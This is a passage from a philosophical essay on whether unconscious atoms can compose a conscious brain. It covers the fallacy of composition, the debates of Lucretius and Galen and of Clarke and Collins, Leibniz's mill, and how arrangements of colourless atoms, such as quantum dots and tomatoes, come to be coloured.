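Even this is an approximation. A helium nucleus has about 0.75% less mass than two protons and two neutrons have separately, because energy escapes when they bind together. A single photon, or particle of light, has no mass, but two photons moving in opposite directions have mass as a pair, because the mass of a system depends on its total energy and momentum. So negative composition is not strictly valid even for mass.

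Shape is an absolute property, but it depends on structure. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst draw four triangles that form a larger triangle in one arrangement and a rectangle in another. Negative composition also fails for shape, since two triangles can form a square although neither is square.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst class the colours red and white among the properties that transfer between parts and wholes. This works for their examples, such as the legs of a chair, but not for atoms, since a red tomato is made of atoms that are not red.

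Govier argues that someone who infers that a biscuit is brown because all its visible parts are brown is right only by luck, because the general form of the argument does not account for how wholes can differ from their parts. Ritola replies that this is not luck, since anyone who understands colour has good reason to believe that the whole will share this property with its parts. Ritola is right when the parts are crumbs, but the justification depends on what we know about colour and the size of the parts, so it would not cover an argument that started from atoms.

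Invisibility fails at least two of Wimsatt's conditions. If we keep adding invisible specks to a pile, the pile eventually becomes visible, so adding parts changes more than the amount. Rearranging the parts also matters, since a gram of water is invisible as vapour spread through a room but visible as a drop.

| Property | If every part has it, does the whole have it? | If no part has it, does the whole lack it? |
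|---|---|---|
| Having mass | Yes | Nearly always, but not for some pairs of photons |
| Being square | Not always | Not always |
| Being red | Yes, for parts large enough to see | Not if the parts are atoms |
| Being visible | Yes | Not if the parts are atoms |

Negative composition requires "yes" in the right-hand column, and none of the four properties earns it without exception.

### Unconscious atoms

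"Every atom in Anna's brain is unconscious, so her brain is unconscious" has the same form as "every cell in Anna's body is invisible, so her body is invisible". The second argument's premise is true, apart from a few unusually large cells, but its conclusion is false, so the form is invalid.

The inference from whole to part is invalid too. Anna's body is visible, but it does not follow that her individual atoms are, just as a yellow dandelion need not have yellow atoms.

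The tests for particular properties also count against negative composition. Consciousness, in the sense that matters here, is absolute, because there either is or isn't something it is like to be a thing. It also appears to depend on structure, since a general anaesthetic can stop a person's experience while leaving almost all the same atoms in the skull. If the brain is what is conscious, its consciousness seems to fail all of Wimsatt's conditions. Nobody expects a brain to stay conscious with its atoms shuffled, and nerve cells constantly excite and inhibit one another.

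However, this reasoning assumes that the brain is the thing that is conscious, which substance dualists deny. They can say that the anaesthetic disrupts a soul's connection to the brain. Panpsychists can say that the structure of a brain determines whether many small experiences form one large one, not whether there is any experience at all. The evidence from anaesthetics therefore shows that we cannot assume a brain is unconscious just because its atoms are, but it does not show that a brain made of unconscious atoms is ever conscious.

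### What the charge leaves standing

An invalid argument can have a true conclusion. "Every atom in this rock is unconscious, so the rock is unconscious" has the same invalid form, but most people rightly accept that the rock is unconscious. Showing that negative composition is invalid removes one reason to believe that brains are unconscious, but it gives no reason to believe that they are conscious. A critic who thinks it does is relying on the direct inference.

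Critics sometimes try to close this gap with analogies. SelfAwarePatterns' 2016 blog post *Consciousness is composed of non-consciousness* points out that the parts of a chair are not chairs, that no single car is traffic, and that living cells consist of molecules that are not alive. Why should consciousness be an exception? These examples refute the general principle that a whole can have only the properties its parts have, but they do not show that consciousness resembles traffic. Once we know where all the cars are and how they are moving, no question remains about whether there is traffic. The hard problem arises because a further question does seem to remain about brains.

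The blogger also argues that consciousness is divisible, because brain damage can remove some of it and leave the rest, as when people with hemispatial neglect lose awareness of one side of the world. But a thing can divide into parts of the same kind, as a flock of sheep divides into smaller flocks. Partial loss of consciousness is therefore compatible with the view that both the lost part and the remaining part consist of simpler experiences.

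The post contains a better argument, which does not rely on analogy. The blogger reasons that if the mind is a system in the physical universe, it must consist of things that are not minds. This is roughly the argument by elimination.

The accusation of fallacy has another limit. It applies only to people who rely on the form of the argument, and an opponent can avoid it by stating a further premise:

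- No atom in Anna's brain is conscious.
- If no atom in a thing is conscious, the thing is not conscious.
- Therefore Anna's brain is not conscious.

This argument is valid. Edwards (1968), in *Composition and the Cosmological Argument*, credits the general point to Richard Cole, who held that supposed fallacies of composition are valid arguments with an unstated premise. The argument about the brown chair relies on the true premise "if all the parts of a chair are a certain colour, the chair is that colour". A similar argument about a machine relies on the false premise "if all the parts of a machine weigh exactly one pound, the machine weighs exactly one pound". Edwards says the only question in both cases is whether the premises are true.

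Ritola adds that a fair critic should not attribute to the arguer a broader premise than the argument needs. Someone who argues that a desk is metal because its parts are metal is making a claim about metal, not about every property a desk might have. Likewise, someone who argues from unconscious atoms to an unconscious brain need not deny that invisible atoms can form a visible body, because they may think that consciousness is special.

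Samuel Clarke argued in the early eighteenth century that a whole can have only the kinds of quality its parts have, and in the twentieth century Wilfrid Sellars required every property of a system to consist in the properties and relations of its parts. A visible body made of invisible cells is not a counterexample to either principle, because size and the reflection of light explain why the body is visible when its cells are not.

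The premise that unconscious atoms cannot form a conscious brain still needs support. If the only reason to believe it is that wholes generally resemble their parts, the accusation of fallacy is justified. A dualist or panpsychist has to give a reason specific to consciousness.

### Arguments from parts as evidence

An invalid argument can still provide evidence for its conclusion. Ritola, for example, looks at the players on a hockey team before the season and forms an expectation of how the team will do. Good players do not guarantee a good team, but teams with better players often finish higher. Finocchiaro also recommends judging arguments from composition by their inductive strength, not just their validity.

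In terms of probability, a fact about the parts supports a conclusion about the whole if the fact is more likely when the conclusion is true than when it is false:

> P(fact about parts | conclusion true) > P(fact about parts | conclusion false)

Good players are more common on good teams than on bad ones, so a good roster is evidence of a good team. The absence of consciousness in atoms may similarly be evidence that a brain is unconscious, since it rules out one way a brain could be conscious, by having conscious atoms. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the other ways are, and so largely on one's prior view of the disputed premise that a conscious brain needs conscious atoms. Someone who accepts that premise will find the evidence decisive, while someone who thinks only the brain's organization matters will hardly change their mind.

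One might try to support the premise from experience. Stones, spoons and clouds all seem to consist of unconscious atoms, and all seem to be unconscious. Edwards defends a step in the cosmological argument for God's existence in the same way. He says that we have never found a whole that lacked an outside cause when each of its parts had one, and that treating the universe as the only exception would beg the question.

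This method has a serious weakness when applied to consciousness, because stones are a poor sample for drawing conclusions about brains. Brains are organized differently, and that organization might be what makes them conscious. David Hume raised a similar objection to the argument that the universe must have a designer because some of its parts do. As Finocchiaro recounts, Hume asked whether watching a hair grow could teach us how a man comes into being. We cannot add brains to the sample either, because that would assume an answer to the disputed question of whether they are conscious arrangements of unconscious atoms.

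A different generalization favours the critics of negative composition. Atoms are not alive, liquid or able to digest food, but some arrangements of them are. Scientists have explained how the parts produce these properties, and people who thought that life needed something more than chemistry were wrong. This gives some reason to expect the same of consciousness, but a weaker one if the explained properties are all matters of structure and function and consciousness is not.

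Critics of other arguments from composition have usually been able to explain why the whole differs from its parts. In 1911, the sociologist Robert Michels argued that even political parties that support democracy inevitably fall under the control of a few leaders, and concluded that democratic societies must too. Finocchiaro (2013) describes two replies in *The fallacy of composition and meta-argumentation*. Robert Dahl pointed out that parties compete with one another, which limits their leaders' power over society. Seymour Martin Lipset added that a democratic society has rules or traditions that prevent any one group from dominating the others.

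Dahl and Lipset each used the relations between the parts to explain why a society could be democratic when its parties were not. Similarly, invisible atoms form a visible body because together they reflect enough light for the eye to detect. To answer negative composition in the same way, a critic would have to identify the relations between atoms that make a brain conscious and explain why they do so. Nobody has done this, and until someone does, the critic can show that negative composition is invalid but not what is wrong with its conclusion.

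## Early debates on whether matter can think

People have argued for more than two thousand years about whether unfeeling matter could form a creature that feels. The Roman poet Lucretius thought it could. His poem *On the Nature of Things*, from the first century BC, presents the philosophy of Epicurus, who held that everything consists of atoms moving in empty space. In the second book, Lucretius argues that atoms have no colour, taste or smell of their own, and then that they have no feeling either.

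### Laughing atoms

Lucretius starts from the everyday observation that grass becomes cattle, cattle become people, and eggs become chicks, so matter that showed no sign of feeling ends up in an animal that feels. This does not settle whether feeling can come from unfeeling atoms, because someone who believes in feeling atoms can say that the atoms in the grass had feelings all along, and a dualist can say that the animal feels because it has a soul.

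Lucretius argued that whether a collection of atoms can feel depends on how small the atoms are, what shape they have, and their "motions, arrangements, positions" (quoted in Kupreeva 2014, *Galen's Theory of Elements*). On his account, this is why a log feels nothing, although it too consists of atoms.

Lucretius also argues directly against the idea that atoms feel. He says that everything we know to have feelings is soft and perishable, whereas atoms are hard and last for ever. If each atom felt as a whole animal does, putting atoms together would produce only a crowd of animals. And if people can feel only because their atoms feel, then presumably they can laugh only because their atoms laugh. He imagines atoms shaking with laughter, weeping, and debating what they are made of. Those atoms would need smaller laughing atoms inside them, and so on without end. According to EpicureanFriends'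 summary, he concludes that people can laugh and be wise without being made of laughing or wise particles.

The joke works against anyone who thinks that parts must share every property of the whole. One of Lucretius's targets was Anaxagoras, who held that bread contains tiny portions of hair. The joke works less well against someone who thinks that feeling is a special case. Laughter, as behaviour, consists of movements of breath and muscles, and nobody finds it mysterious that these have parts that do not laugh. The dispute is over whether the amusement behind the laughter could come from unfeeling parts.

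### Galen's needle

The physician Galen attacked the atomists in the second century AD, in *On the Elements According to Hippocrates*. He argued that anything that feels pain must be able both to change and to perceive. Wood and stone change when heated or split, but they feel nothing. Atoms, as Epicurus described them, can do neither. They are too hard to break, and they never become warm, cold, wet or dry.

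Suppose someone pricks an animal's skin with the finest needle. The animal feels pain. But if the needle touches a single atom, that atom is not wounded and feels nothing. If it touches two, the second atom is no more vulnerable than the first. Kupreeva sets the argument out as a sorites, the kind of argument that proves there are no heaps by adding one grain at a time:

> One atom feels no pain when a needle pricks it.
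> If *n* atoms feel no pain, then *n* + 1 atoms feel no pain.
> Therefore no number of atoms feels pain.

Galen knew that such arguments can go wrong. In another work, he pointed out that the same reasoning would imply that mountains and clouds don't exist. But he thought it was fair to use this reasoning against the atomists because their atoms merely lie side by side, like a pile of wheat, barley, chickpeas and beans.

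The atomists had a good answer to Galen. Lucretius wrote that pain occurs when some force shakes the atoms in living flesh out of their places. A needle can do this without altering any atom, just as a ball can scatter skittles without changing any of them. So the arrangement can meet Galen's first condition even if its atoms cannot. An atomist can also reject the second line of the sorites, because feeling depends on how the atoms fit together, not on how many there are. Galen could still ask at what point an arrangement begins to feel. An atomist might not know, but that would not show that no arrangement feels, just as not knowing how many grains of sand make a heap does not show that there are no heaps.

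Galen did not accept negative composition himself. He considered four kinds of element, and thought that two of them could form a body that feels:

| Can the elements change their qualities? | Can the elements feel? | Could a body consisting of them feel? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, the body would have the capacity to feel, but nothing could affect it, so it would never feel anything. The third row is the important one here. Galen believed that living things consist of earth, air, fire and water, which can transform one another. He wrote that after many such changes, something insentient may become sentient, as something black may become white.

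Galen denied that merely putting unchanging things together could produce a new kind of property. He held that shapes produce shapes and small magnitudes produce larger ones, but shapes do not produce magnitudes. Similarly, a house has only the kinds of property that its bricks, stones and timber have. The scholar R. J. Hankinson took Galen to mean that no whole can have a new kind of property, but Kupreeva argues that Galen ruled this out only for wholes whose parts sit side by side unchanged.

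Galen's theory raises much the same question as the atomists', because it is also puzzling how heating and moistening earth, rather than rearranging hard atoms, could produce pain. Kupreeva notes that Galen was trying only to establish what sensation requires, not to explain it fully. His arguments had a long influence. According to *An Epitome of Galen's On the Elements Ascribed to Ḥunayn ibn Isḥāq* (2015), early atomists in Islamic theology studied them closely.

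### Clarke's argument

The dispute revived in England after John Locke published *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1690. Locke wrote that we may never know whether a purely material being can think. He thought God might have given suitably arranged matter the power of thought, and saw no reason why this should be harder for God than attaching an immaterial soul to a body. Two years later, the clergyman Richard Bentley claimed in his sermon *Matter and Motion Cannot Think* that not even God could make a body think.

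In 1706, the scholar Henry Dodwell argued that the soul dies with the body unless God intervenes. Samuel Clarke, a clergyman and a leading defender of Newton's physics, replied in an open letter that included a proof that the soul is immaterial. Anthony Collins, a wealthy freethinker who had befriended Locke near the end of Locke's life, attacked the proof. Clarke and Collins exchanged pamphlets until 1708. Attfield reports in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* (1977) that the correspondence ran to more than 400 pages and six editions.

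Clarke's argument, in Attfield's reconstruction, has three premises:

1. All matter is divisible, at least by God, so every material thing has parts.
2. The qualities of a compound are the sum or result of qualities of the same sort in its parts.
3. No part of the brain has any quality like consciousness.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that if a brain were conscious, its consciousness would have to result from something similar in its parts. Premise 3 rules this out. Clarke concluded that the thing that thinks is not material.

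Premises 2 and 3 together imply that no arrangement of unconscious atoms is conscious. Clarke derived this claim from a general principle about wholes and parts, which he could support with examples. The height of a wall, for instance, is the sum of the heights of its layers of brick and mortar. He held the principle because he thought that if a whole had a quality unlike anything in its parts, that quality would have come from nothing.

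Clarke added a thought experiment, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) quotes, about three hundred particles spaced a mile apart. He took it as obvious that they are not one conscious being. If they were brought together until they touched, they would still be three hundred distinct things, and Clarke asked how their new positions could make them one conscious being. He thought that even conscious particles would form only a multitude of separate consciousnesses. This second argument, from the unity of consciousness, is aimed at panpsychists as well as materialists. *The Achilles Argument and the Nature of Matter in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (2008) describes its main assumption, that only an "individual being" can be conscious, and notes that Clarke and Collins agreed that bodies lack this unity.

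The thought experiment is weaker than it looks, because particles a mile apart hardly affect one another, while particles in a brain interact constantly. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on interaction will expect the distance to matter.

Magnets and flowers seem to be counterexamples to premise 2, since they have powers that their particles lack. Clarke defended the premise by dividing so-called qualities into three classes. Size and motion really belong to matter. Heat, colour, taste and sound are effects that matter produces in a perceiver, and so belong to the perceiver's mind. Magnetism, electrical attraction and gravity are only names for the effects of certain motions. Clarke thought that gravity was the effect of God continually pushing bodies towards each other. Premise 2 applies only to real qualities, and Clarke counted consciousness as one.

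### Collins's replies

Collins first objected that this was an argument from ignorance, because Clarke had listed the qualities of matter he knew about and inferred that matter could have no others. In the 1707 pamphlet excerpted in Barham and Keck's *Does Matter Think?*, Collins insisted that Clarke needed to prove that no system of matter can have a power of a new kind. Until Clarke did, Collins argued, it was just as reasonable to suppose that different particles have different powers, which combine into a power that no particle has alone.

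Collins pointed out that the particles of a sweet substance can produce the sensation of sweetness when they are together in the right form, but not when they are separate, and that no piece of a clock is a clock. He held that the different powers of the parts would cause the whole's new power, so it would not come from nothing. The particles of the brain might similarly each contribute to thinking without being conscious.

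He uses the eye as an example. A piece of matter still has some size, and may still have motion, however we divide or alter it. But a slight change to one part of an eye can end the eye's power to contribute to sight. That power must therefore belong to the eye in a different way from its size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this idea with Wimsatt's account of emergent properties.

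Clarke replied that the eye's power to see was not a real quality. He had also misunderstood Collins's earlier example of a rose, taking Collins to mean the scent, which Clarke placed in the mind, when Collins meant the organization of the particles that causes it. As the examples accumulated, Clarke had to call more and more qualities unreal. This protected his principle, but if he could dismiss every counterexample as a mere name, the example of the wall and its bricks was no longer much evidence for the principle.

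The charge of ignorance is fair because Clarke presented his argument as a proof. It supports Collins's own view less, since showing that matter might have an unknown power to think does not give a reason to believe that it has one.

### Circles and musical instruments

In a later pamphlet, Collins argued that the phrase "of the same sort" in premise 2 was ambiguous. He distinguished "numerical" powers, which are specific, from "generical" powers, which are general kinds. Roundness, for example, is a numerical power that falls under the generical power of shape. Likewise, the motion that enables an eye to see is a numerical power that falls under the generical power of motion.

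If "the same sort" means the same numerical power, premise 2 is false. A round body does not have round parts, and a musical instrument can produce a harmony that no part could produce alone. If the phrase means the same generical power, Collins accepted premise 2, since a thing's shape results from the shapes of its parts and its motion from their motions. But he thought this was harmless because he took consciousness to be a specific kind of motion, so the brain's particles would only need to move, not to be conscious.

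Clarke answered that a circle and its arcs are alike in the way that matters. A circle with radius *r*, centred where the two axes cross, has the equation

> x² + y² = r²

Every point on each arc of a circle satisfies the circle's equation. The arcs are not circles, but they have the same curvature that makes the circle round, so joining them produces nothing new. According to Clarke, harmony is motion in the instrument, the air and the ear, where it results from the motions of parts, and sound in the mind, where it results from other sounds. In both cases, the quality results from qualities of its own kind.

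Samuel Clarke argued that consciousness does not belong to the same general kind as motion. Against Collins, he quoted the materialist Thomas Hobbes, who had written that motion can produce only more motion.

This part of the debate depends on how broad a "sort" is. If sorts are narrow, premise 2 fails for roundness. If they are broad, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 3 begs the question against Collins, who thinks consciousness and the motion of particles belong to the same sort. Clarke can say only that consciousness does not seem at all like motion.

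Collins could reply that heat does not seem like motion either, yet the heat in a kettle is the motion of its molecules. Clarke could answer that the motion is in the kettle and the feeling of warmth is in the mind. Nobody can treat consciousness itself this way, because the feeling assigned to the mind is already part of consciousness. This is Clarke's best point, and it does not depend on any general rule about parts and wholes.

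### The extended soul

Collins then turned the argument against Clarke's own theory. Clarke believed that whatever exists must be somewhere, and that a soul must be present where a body is in order to move it. He therefore allowed that souls might be extended, or spread out in space. But if an extended thing is divisible, at least by God, then an extended soul has parts, and by Clarke's argument it cannot be conscious. If God can instead make an extended soul that is indivisible, God could presumably also make an indivisible piece of matter, and Clarke's argument would not show that this matter cannot think.

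According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Samuel Clarke* (2003), Clarke suggested that souls might be like regions of space, which are extended but cannot be separated from their neighbours. He also called these difficulties "wide of the main question", since they did not show any mistake in his proof (*From Four Defences of a Letter to Mr. Dodwell*, printed in Vailati 1998).

Neither answer is satisfactory. The thought experiment depended on the particles being distinct, not on whether anyone could separate them, and the left half of an extended soul is distinct from its right half. Attfield considers whether Clarke could have avoided the problem by denying that souls are extended, but Clarke would then have had to explain how unextended souls move bodies.

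Collins's retort also shows how much Clarke's argument depends on premise 1. Clarke thought that matter was infinitely divisible, so no particle could be a true individual. Physicists have found no parts inside an electron. If electrons have none, Clarke's argument rules out a conscious brain but not a conscious electron. It would be compatible with the strange view, proposed by the forum contributor who talked of "alchemy", that each of us is a single conscious atom.

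### Did either of them win?

The philosopher Marleen Rozemond thinks that Clarke won. In *Can Matter Think?*, she traces Clarke's rejection of emergence, the appearance in a whole of qualities unlike those of its parts, to his view that an effect must resemble its cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks Collins gave up the crucial point when he agreed that compounds and their parts always share generical powers. He began by saying that consciousness was something new in the whole and ended by calling it a kind of motion, which she considers an unattractive version of the identity theory. He could have resisted Clarke's argument by denying that causes must resemble their effects, as David Hume later did.

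The encyclopedia entry disagrees and calls the result a stand-off. Collins introduced his distinction to expose a mistake in Clarke's argument, so he probably didn't mean it as a concession. He also followed Locke in thinking that God could make exceptions to the rule that causes resemble effects. Locke believed that God had already done so, since motions in the brain give us ideas of colour and sound that are nothing like motion.

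Rozemond is right that Collins's concession limits his options, but the concession does not refute him, because the identity theory still has serious defenders. The appeal to God helps him less. If matter can think only because God makes an exception for it, then consciousness does not follow from the nature and arrangement of the matter, but physicalism requires that it does.

Attfield examines premise 2 itself. He suggests that when Clarke says that one quality "results" from others, he means that we can deduce it logically. But the qualities of the parts are never enough for this. Two curves, each with all its points at an equal distance from some centre, might form a circle or an S, depending on how they are placed. We also need what Attfield calls a "proposition of composition", a statement of how the parts are related that does not mention the whole. The premise then becomes:

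> qualities of the parts + proposition of composition ⇒ quality of the whole

where the arrow means "logically implies" and the qualities on both sides are of the same sort. This works for circles, for the height of a wall and for the combined weight of a horse and cart.

Attfield argues that the premise fails for a clock. Suppose we use the word "clock" only for things that can show the time when someone winds them up. We could describe every spring, cogwheel and hand, and how they fit together, then add that the device could not show the time, without contradicting ourselves. So the ability to show the time does not follow logically from the description. The same is true of a horse's ability to run. The premise also fails as a claim about scientific explanation, because physiologists do not explain running by finding smaller powers of running in the muscles and nerves.

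The example has a weakness. A description of a clock's parts does not by itself imply that the clock will work, but an engineer who also knew the laws of mechanics could predict how the hands would move. So the clock refutes Clarke's principle if we read the principle as a claim of pure logic, but the parts and the laws of nature still fully explain the clock's power. The example does not help to answer whether the same laws would allow anyone to deduce that a brain is conscious.

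Attfield does not think Collins wins either. If we regard a brain as merely an aggregate of particles, Clarke was right that its qualities follow from theirs. A collection of human parts could also, without contradiction, be correctly arranged and yet unable to think, which is close to the idea of a philosophical zombie. Attfield concludes that consciousness is an irreducible quality of a whole animal or human being, not of the brain. Since animals live and move, he sees no reason why they should not also be conscious, and so no need for an immaterial soul.

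This compromise is appealing, but it leaves much of the original problem unsolved. An animal is still an arrangement of atoms, so Attfield in effect accepts the conclusion of the argument by elimination. Calling the animal's consciousness irreducible means that it does not follow from facts about the atoms. That does not explain why some arrangements of atoms are conscious and others are not.

### Leibniz's mill

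Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz offered a different argument in his *Monadology* of 1714. He imagined a machine whose structure enables it to think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until we could walk inside it as we would enter a mill. We would find parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz wrote that perception is "inexplicable in terms of mechanical reasons, that is, through shapes and motions" (translation used by Pomona College's *Leibniz on Mind and Body*, 2025). He concluded that perception must belong to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

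Leibniz claims that no one, however patient, could work out from the pushing of the mill's parts that the mill perceives something, or why. This differs from negative composition, which would infer that the mill has no perception because a visitor sees none in any cog. That inference would be poor, since someone walking among the enlarged transistors of Yudkowsky's chess computer would not see a plan in any of them either. The chess computer differs from the mill as Leibniz sees it, because a patient visitor could trace how the transistors select a move.

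*Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* treats the mill as an illustration, not an essential part of the argument. On this reading, Leibniz argues that mechanical matter cannot perceive because perception has no mechanical explanation. In *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think*, Rozemond discusses readings on which Leibniz has a more specific reason, that perception is active while matter is passive. This version is mostly of historical interest because it depends on a theory of matter that physicists have abandoned.

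The more general version of Leibniz's argument is harder to dismiss, but it assumes that matter can do only what mechanics can explain. Leibniz could assume this because he took mechanical matter to have only size, shape and motion. If perception does not follow from those properties, then matter of that kind does not have it. But physicists have since added charge, spin and other properties to the list, and atoms may have still others that physics does not describe. Leibniz's argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that shapes and motions alone could produce a conscious being, but not to doubt that an arrangement of atoms could be one.

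## The colour of objects

People often compare a conscious brain to a red tomato, whose atoms are not red. But "red" has at least three meanings, and the step from colourless atoms to a red tomato is safer for some of them than for others:

- **Optical redness.** A thing is red if it mainly reflects, transmits or emits light of long visible wavelengths, roughly 620 to 750 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre).
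- **The power to look red.** A thing is red if it would look red to people with ordinary colour vision in good light.
- **Red as we see it.** This is the quality a tomato appears to have when someone looks at it, and that cherries and strawberries appear to have too.

Byrne and Hilbert (2003), in *Color realism and color science*, distinguish physical colour from colour as we see it, but add that the two may turn out to be the same, as salt turned out to be sodium chloride. They also warn against confusing the quality a tomato appears to have with a quality of the experience of seeing it. That experience is an event, presumably in the brain, and is not itself red, just as the word "red" is not.

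### Is a single atom colourless?

Some chemical atoms do emit coloured light. Sodium atoms give old street lamps their yellow glow, and cadmium vapour in an electric lamp emits red light at 644 nm, along with green and blue. Physicists have photographed a single strontium ion, an atom that has lost an electron, by lighting it with a laser and using a long exposure. It appears in the photograph as a bluish dot.

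The atoms in a tomato are not red in the way its skin is. The skin reflects much of the long-wavelength light that falls on it and absorbs most of the rest. A lone atom absorbs only at a few sharply defined wavelengths, and it is over a thousand times smaller than a wavelength of visible light, so it has no surface that could reflect light as the skin does. The tomato gets its colour mostly from lycopene, a molecule of 40 carbon and 56 hydrogen atoms. Separate carbon and hydrogen atoms absorb mainly ultraviolet light, but lycopene absorbs blue and green light because some of its electrons spread out along a chain of carbon atoms.

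It is even clearer for the basic constituents of matter than for atoms that none of them is red. A free electron has no energy levels to jump between and scatters all visible wavelengths about equally. Even the red light from a cadmium atom depends on how its nucleus and 48 electrons are arranged.

### Crystals that change colour with size

Quantum dots, which are semiconductor crystals a few nanometres across, show how an arrangement can determine a colour. According to the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Quantum dots* (2023), they have the same structure and composition as larger crystals of the same material, but different optical properties. *Semiconductor Nanocrystals Hybridized with Functional Ligands* reports that cadmium selenide dots 1.2 nm across emit violet light at about 400 nm, 3.8 nm dots with a zinc sulphide coating emit yellowish-green light at around 560 nm, and dots more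 than 12 nm across emit deep red light at close to 700 nm.

In 1983, Louis Brus and his colleagues saw crystal size affect how a solution of cadmium sulphide absorbed light. The fresh crystals were about 4.5 nm across. Within a day, crystals had dissolved and re-formed as larger ones, about 12.5 nm across. The large crystals absorbed light much as ordinary cadmium sulphide does, while the small ones absorbed light of shorter wavelengths. The solution contained the same cadmium and sulphur atoms on both days, but in a different arrangement.

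The explanation starts with the electrons. In a semiconductor, an energy gap separates the levels that electrons normally fill from the empty levels above. Light with enough energy lifts an electron across the gap and leaves behind a "hole", which acts like a positive charge. When the electron falls back, the crystal can emit light. The wavelength λ of light depends on its energy E:

> λ = hc/E, or about 1240/E, with λ in nanometres and E in electronvolts (eV)

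Here h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. A larger gap therefore means a shorter wavelength, and so bluer light.

A small crystal has a larger gap because electrons behave like waves. Imagine an electron trapped in a box of length L. The longest wave that fits has a wavelength of 2L, since it must vanish at both ends. A particle's momentum is h divided by its wavelength, so this electron's momentum is h/2L. Its kinetic energy is the square of its momentum divided by twice its mass m:

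> E = (h/2L)²/2m = h²/8mL²

Halving the box quadruples the energy. The lowest energy in a sphere of radius R follows the same formula, with R in place of L. Brus combined this energy with the gap of a large crystal and subtracted a term for the attraction between the electron and the hole. Enyoh (2026), in *Excitonic and Optical Transduction Mechanisms in Quantum Dot Sensors*, gives an equivalent form of his equation:

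> E = E_gap + h²/8μR² − 1.8e²/4πε₀εR

In this equation, e is the electron's charge and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The symbol μ stands for the combined effective mass of the electron and hole, and ε measures how much the material weakens the attraction between them. For cadmium selenide, μ is about a tenth of an electron's ordinary mass and ε is about 10. *Förster Resonance Energy Transfer between Quantum Dot Donors and Quantum Dot Acceptors* puts the gap of a large crystal at 1.74 eV. With R in nanometres, the equation becomes:

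> E ≈ 1.74 + 3.76/R² − 0.26/R

*Luminescent Down‐Conversion Semiconductor Quantum Dots and Aligned Quantum Rods* reports the energy of the first absorption peak for dots of two sizes, and we can compare these energies with the formula. The dots emit light at slightly lower energies.

| Radius | Approximate number of atoms | Energy from the formula | Measured energy | Wavelength at the measured energy |
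|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.15 nm | 11,000 | 1.90 eV | 1.88 eV | 660 nm (red) |
| 0.60 nm | 30 | 11.8 eV | 3.02 eV | 411 nm (violet) |

The formula is very accurate for the large dot. For the tiny one, it gets the direction of the change right but the amount badly wrong. *Quantum dot sensors for heavy metal detection* explains that the formula treats the crystal's surface as a wall that no electron can penetrate, and that it becomes less accurate when a crystal is so small that its individual atoms matter.

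Calculations that include the individual atoms do better. Those in *Excitonic effects and optical properties of passivated CdSe clusters* closely follow the measured trend, with errors of a few tenths of an electronvolt, but fail for the smallest cluster, which has only ten atoms. These errors give no reason to think that a new law of nature applies in small crystals, since the methods all rely on approximations and work well where those approximations are good.

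The wavelength therefore follows from the atoms, their arrangement and the general laws of quantum mechanics, so physicists do not need a separate law that crystals of a certain size glow red. Cadmium's red line is at 644 nm in every cadmium lamp, whereas the light from a dot depends on how many atoms it contains and how they fit together. The arrangement clearly has an optical property that its atoms lack, and we can explain why.

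Clarke could have accepted this example, because the energies of electrons and the energy of light are qualities of the same general sort. Whether a tomato's redness is also a quality of that sort depends on what redness is.

### Redness as a way of reflecting light

Byrne and Hilbert are physicalists about colour. They argue that red as we see it is a physical property of objects, a type of reflectance, because reflectance meets three requirements. Redness must belong to a tomato's surface, because that is what looks red. It must persist through changes of lighting, since a tomato does not seem to change colour when someone carries it from a sunny garden into a kitchen. It must also be something that a visual system could detect using the eye's three kinds of colour receptor, called cones.

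Surfaces with very different reflectances can look exactly alike, because the eye responds only to how strongly the light stimulates each kind of cone. So Byrne and Hilbert identify redness with a class of reflectances. A physicist would find the class a strange assortment, but Byrne and Hilbert point out that the reflectance of rubies would have belonged to it even if humans had never evolved. To include traffic lights, which emit light, they replace reflectance with "productance", a surface's disposition to reflect, transmit or emit light in certain proportions to the light falling on it.

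If an object's redness follows from how its atoms affect light, an arrangement of colourless atoms can be red in the same straightforward way that it can be square.

The main objection is that colours resemble one another in ways that the corresponding reflectances do not. Purple looks more like blue than like green, and every orange looks both reddish and yellowish. Byrne and Hilbert reply that colour experience represents objects as having proportions of four basic hues, so a tomato might look 80% red and 20% yellow. They hold that these hues are physical properties, which the visual system picks out by comparing the responses of the cones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) notes that several philosophers reject this reply. It also describes recent work by Wayne Wright, who argues that the evidence does not support the special role both sides had assumed for the four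 hues.

Differences in how people see colour are a harder problem. Two people with normal vision can disagree about whether a sample is pure green or slightly bluish, and nothing in the sample's reflectance seems to make one of them right. This is a serious problem for claims about precise shades, but a much smaller one for the claim that tomatoes are red, because nearly everyone with normal vision agrees that they are.

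### Redness as a power

In his *Essay*, Locke separates the ideas in our minds from the qualities in objects that produce them. He calls size, shape and motion primary qualities, which every particle has. Colours, sounds and tastes are secondary qualities, which he says are only powers to produce sensations in us through the primary qualities of particles too small to see.

Locke gives two examples that link an object's colour to the arrangement of its particles. Pounding an almond turns its clear white to a dirty colour, and he asks what a pestle could change except the almond's texture, meaning the way its particles fit together. Porphyry, a red and white stone, loses its colours in the dark. Locke thought the stone itself does not change when the light goes, because day and night it has a "configuration of particles" that can produce the idea of red when light bounces off it.

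Modern dispositionalists develop this into the view that to be red is to be disposed to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. They can agree that a tomato is red and its atoms are not, because the tomato has this disposition and none of its atoms has it alone. Levine (1998) explains in *Physicalism and objective colour* that colour on this view is real but depends on the mind.

Byrne and Hilbert object that square things are disposed to look square, yet nobody thinks squareness is a disposition to look square. Why should the definition of colour mention perceivers if the definition of shape does not? Locke answered that our idea of a square resembles something in the object, while our idea of red does not. His answer depends on his theory that some ideas resemble things, which many philosophers now reject.

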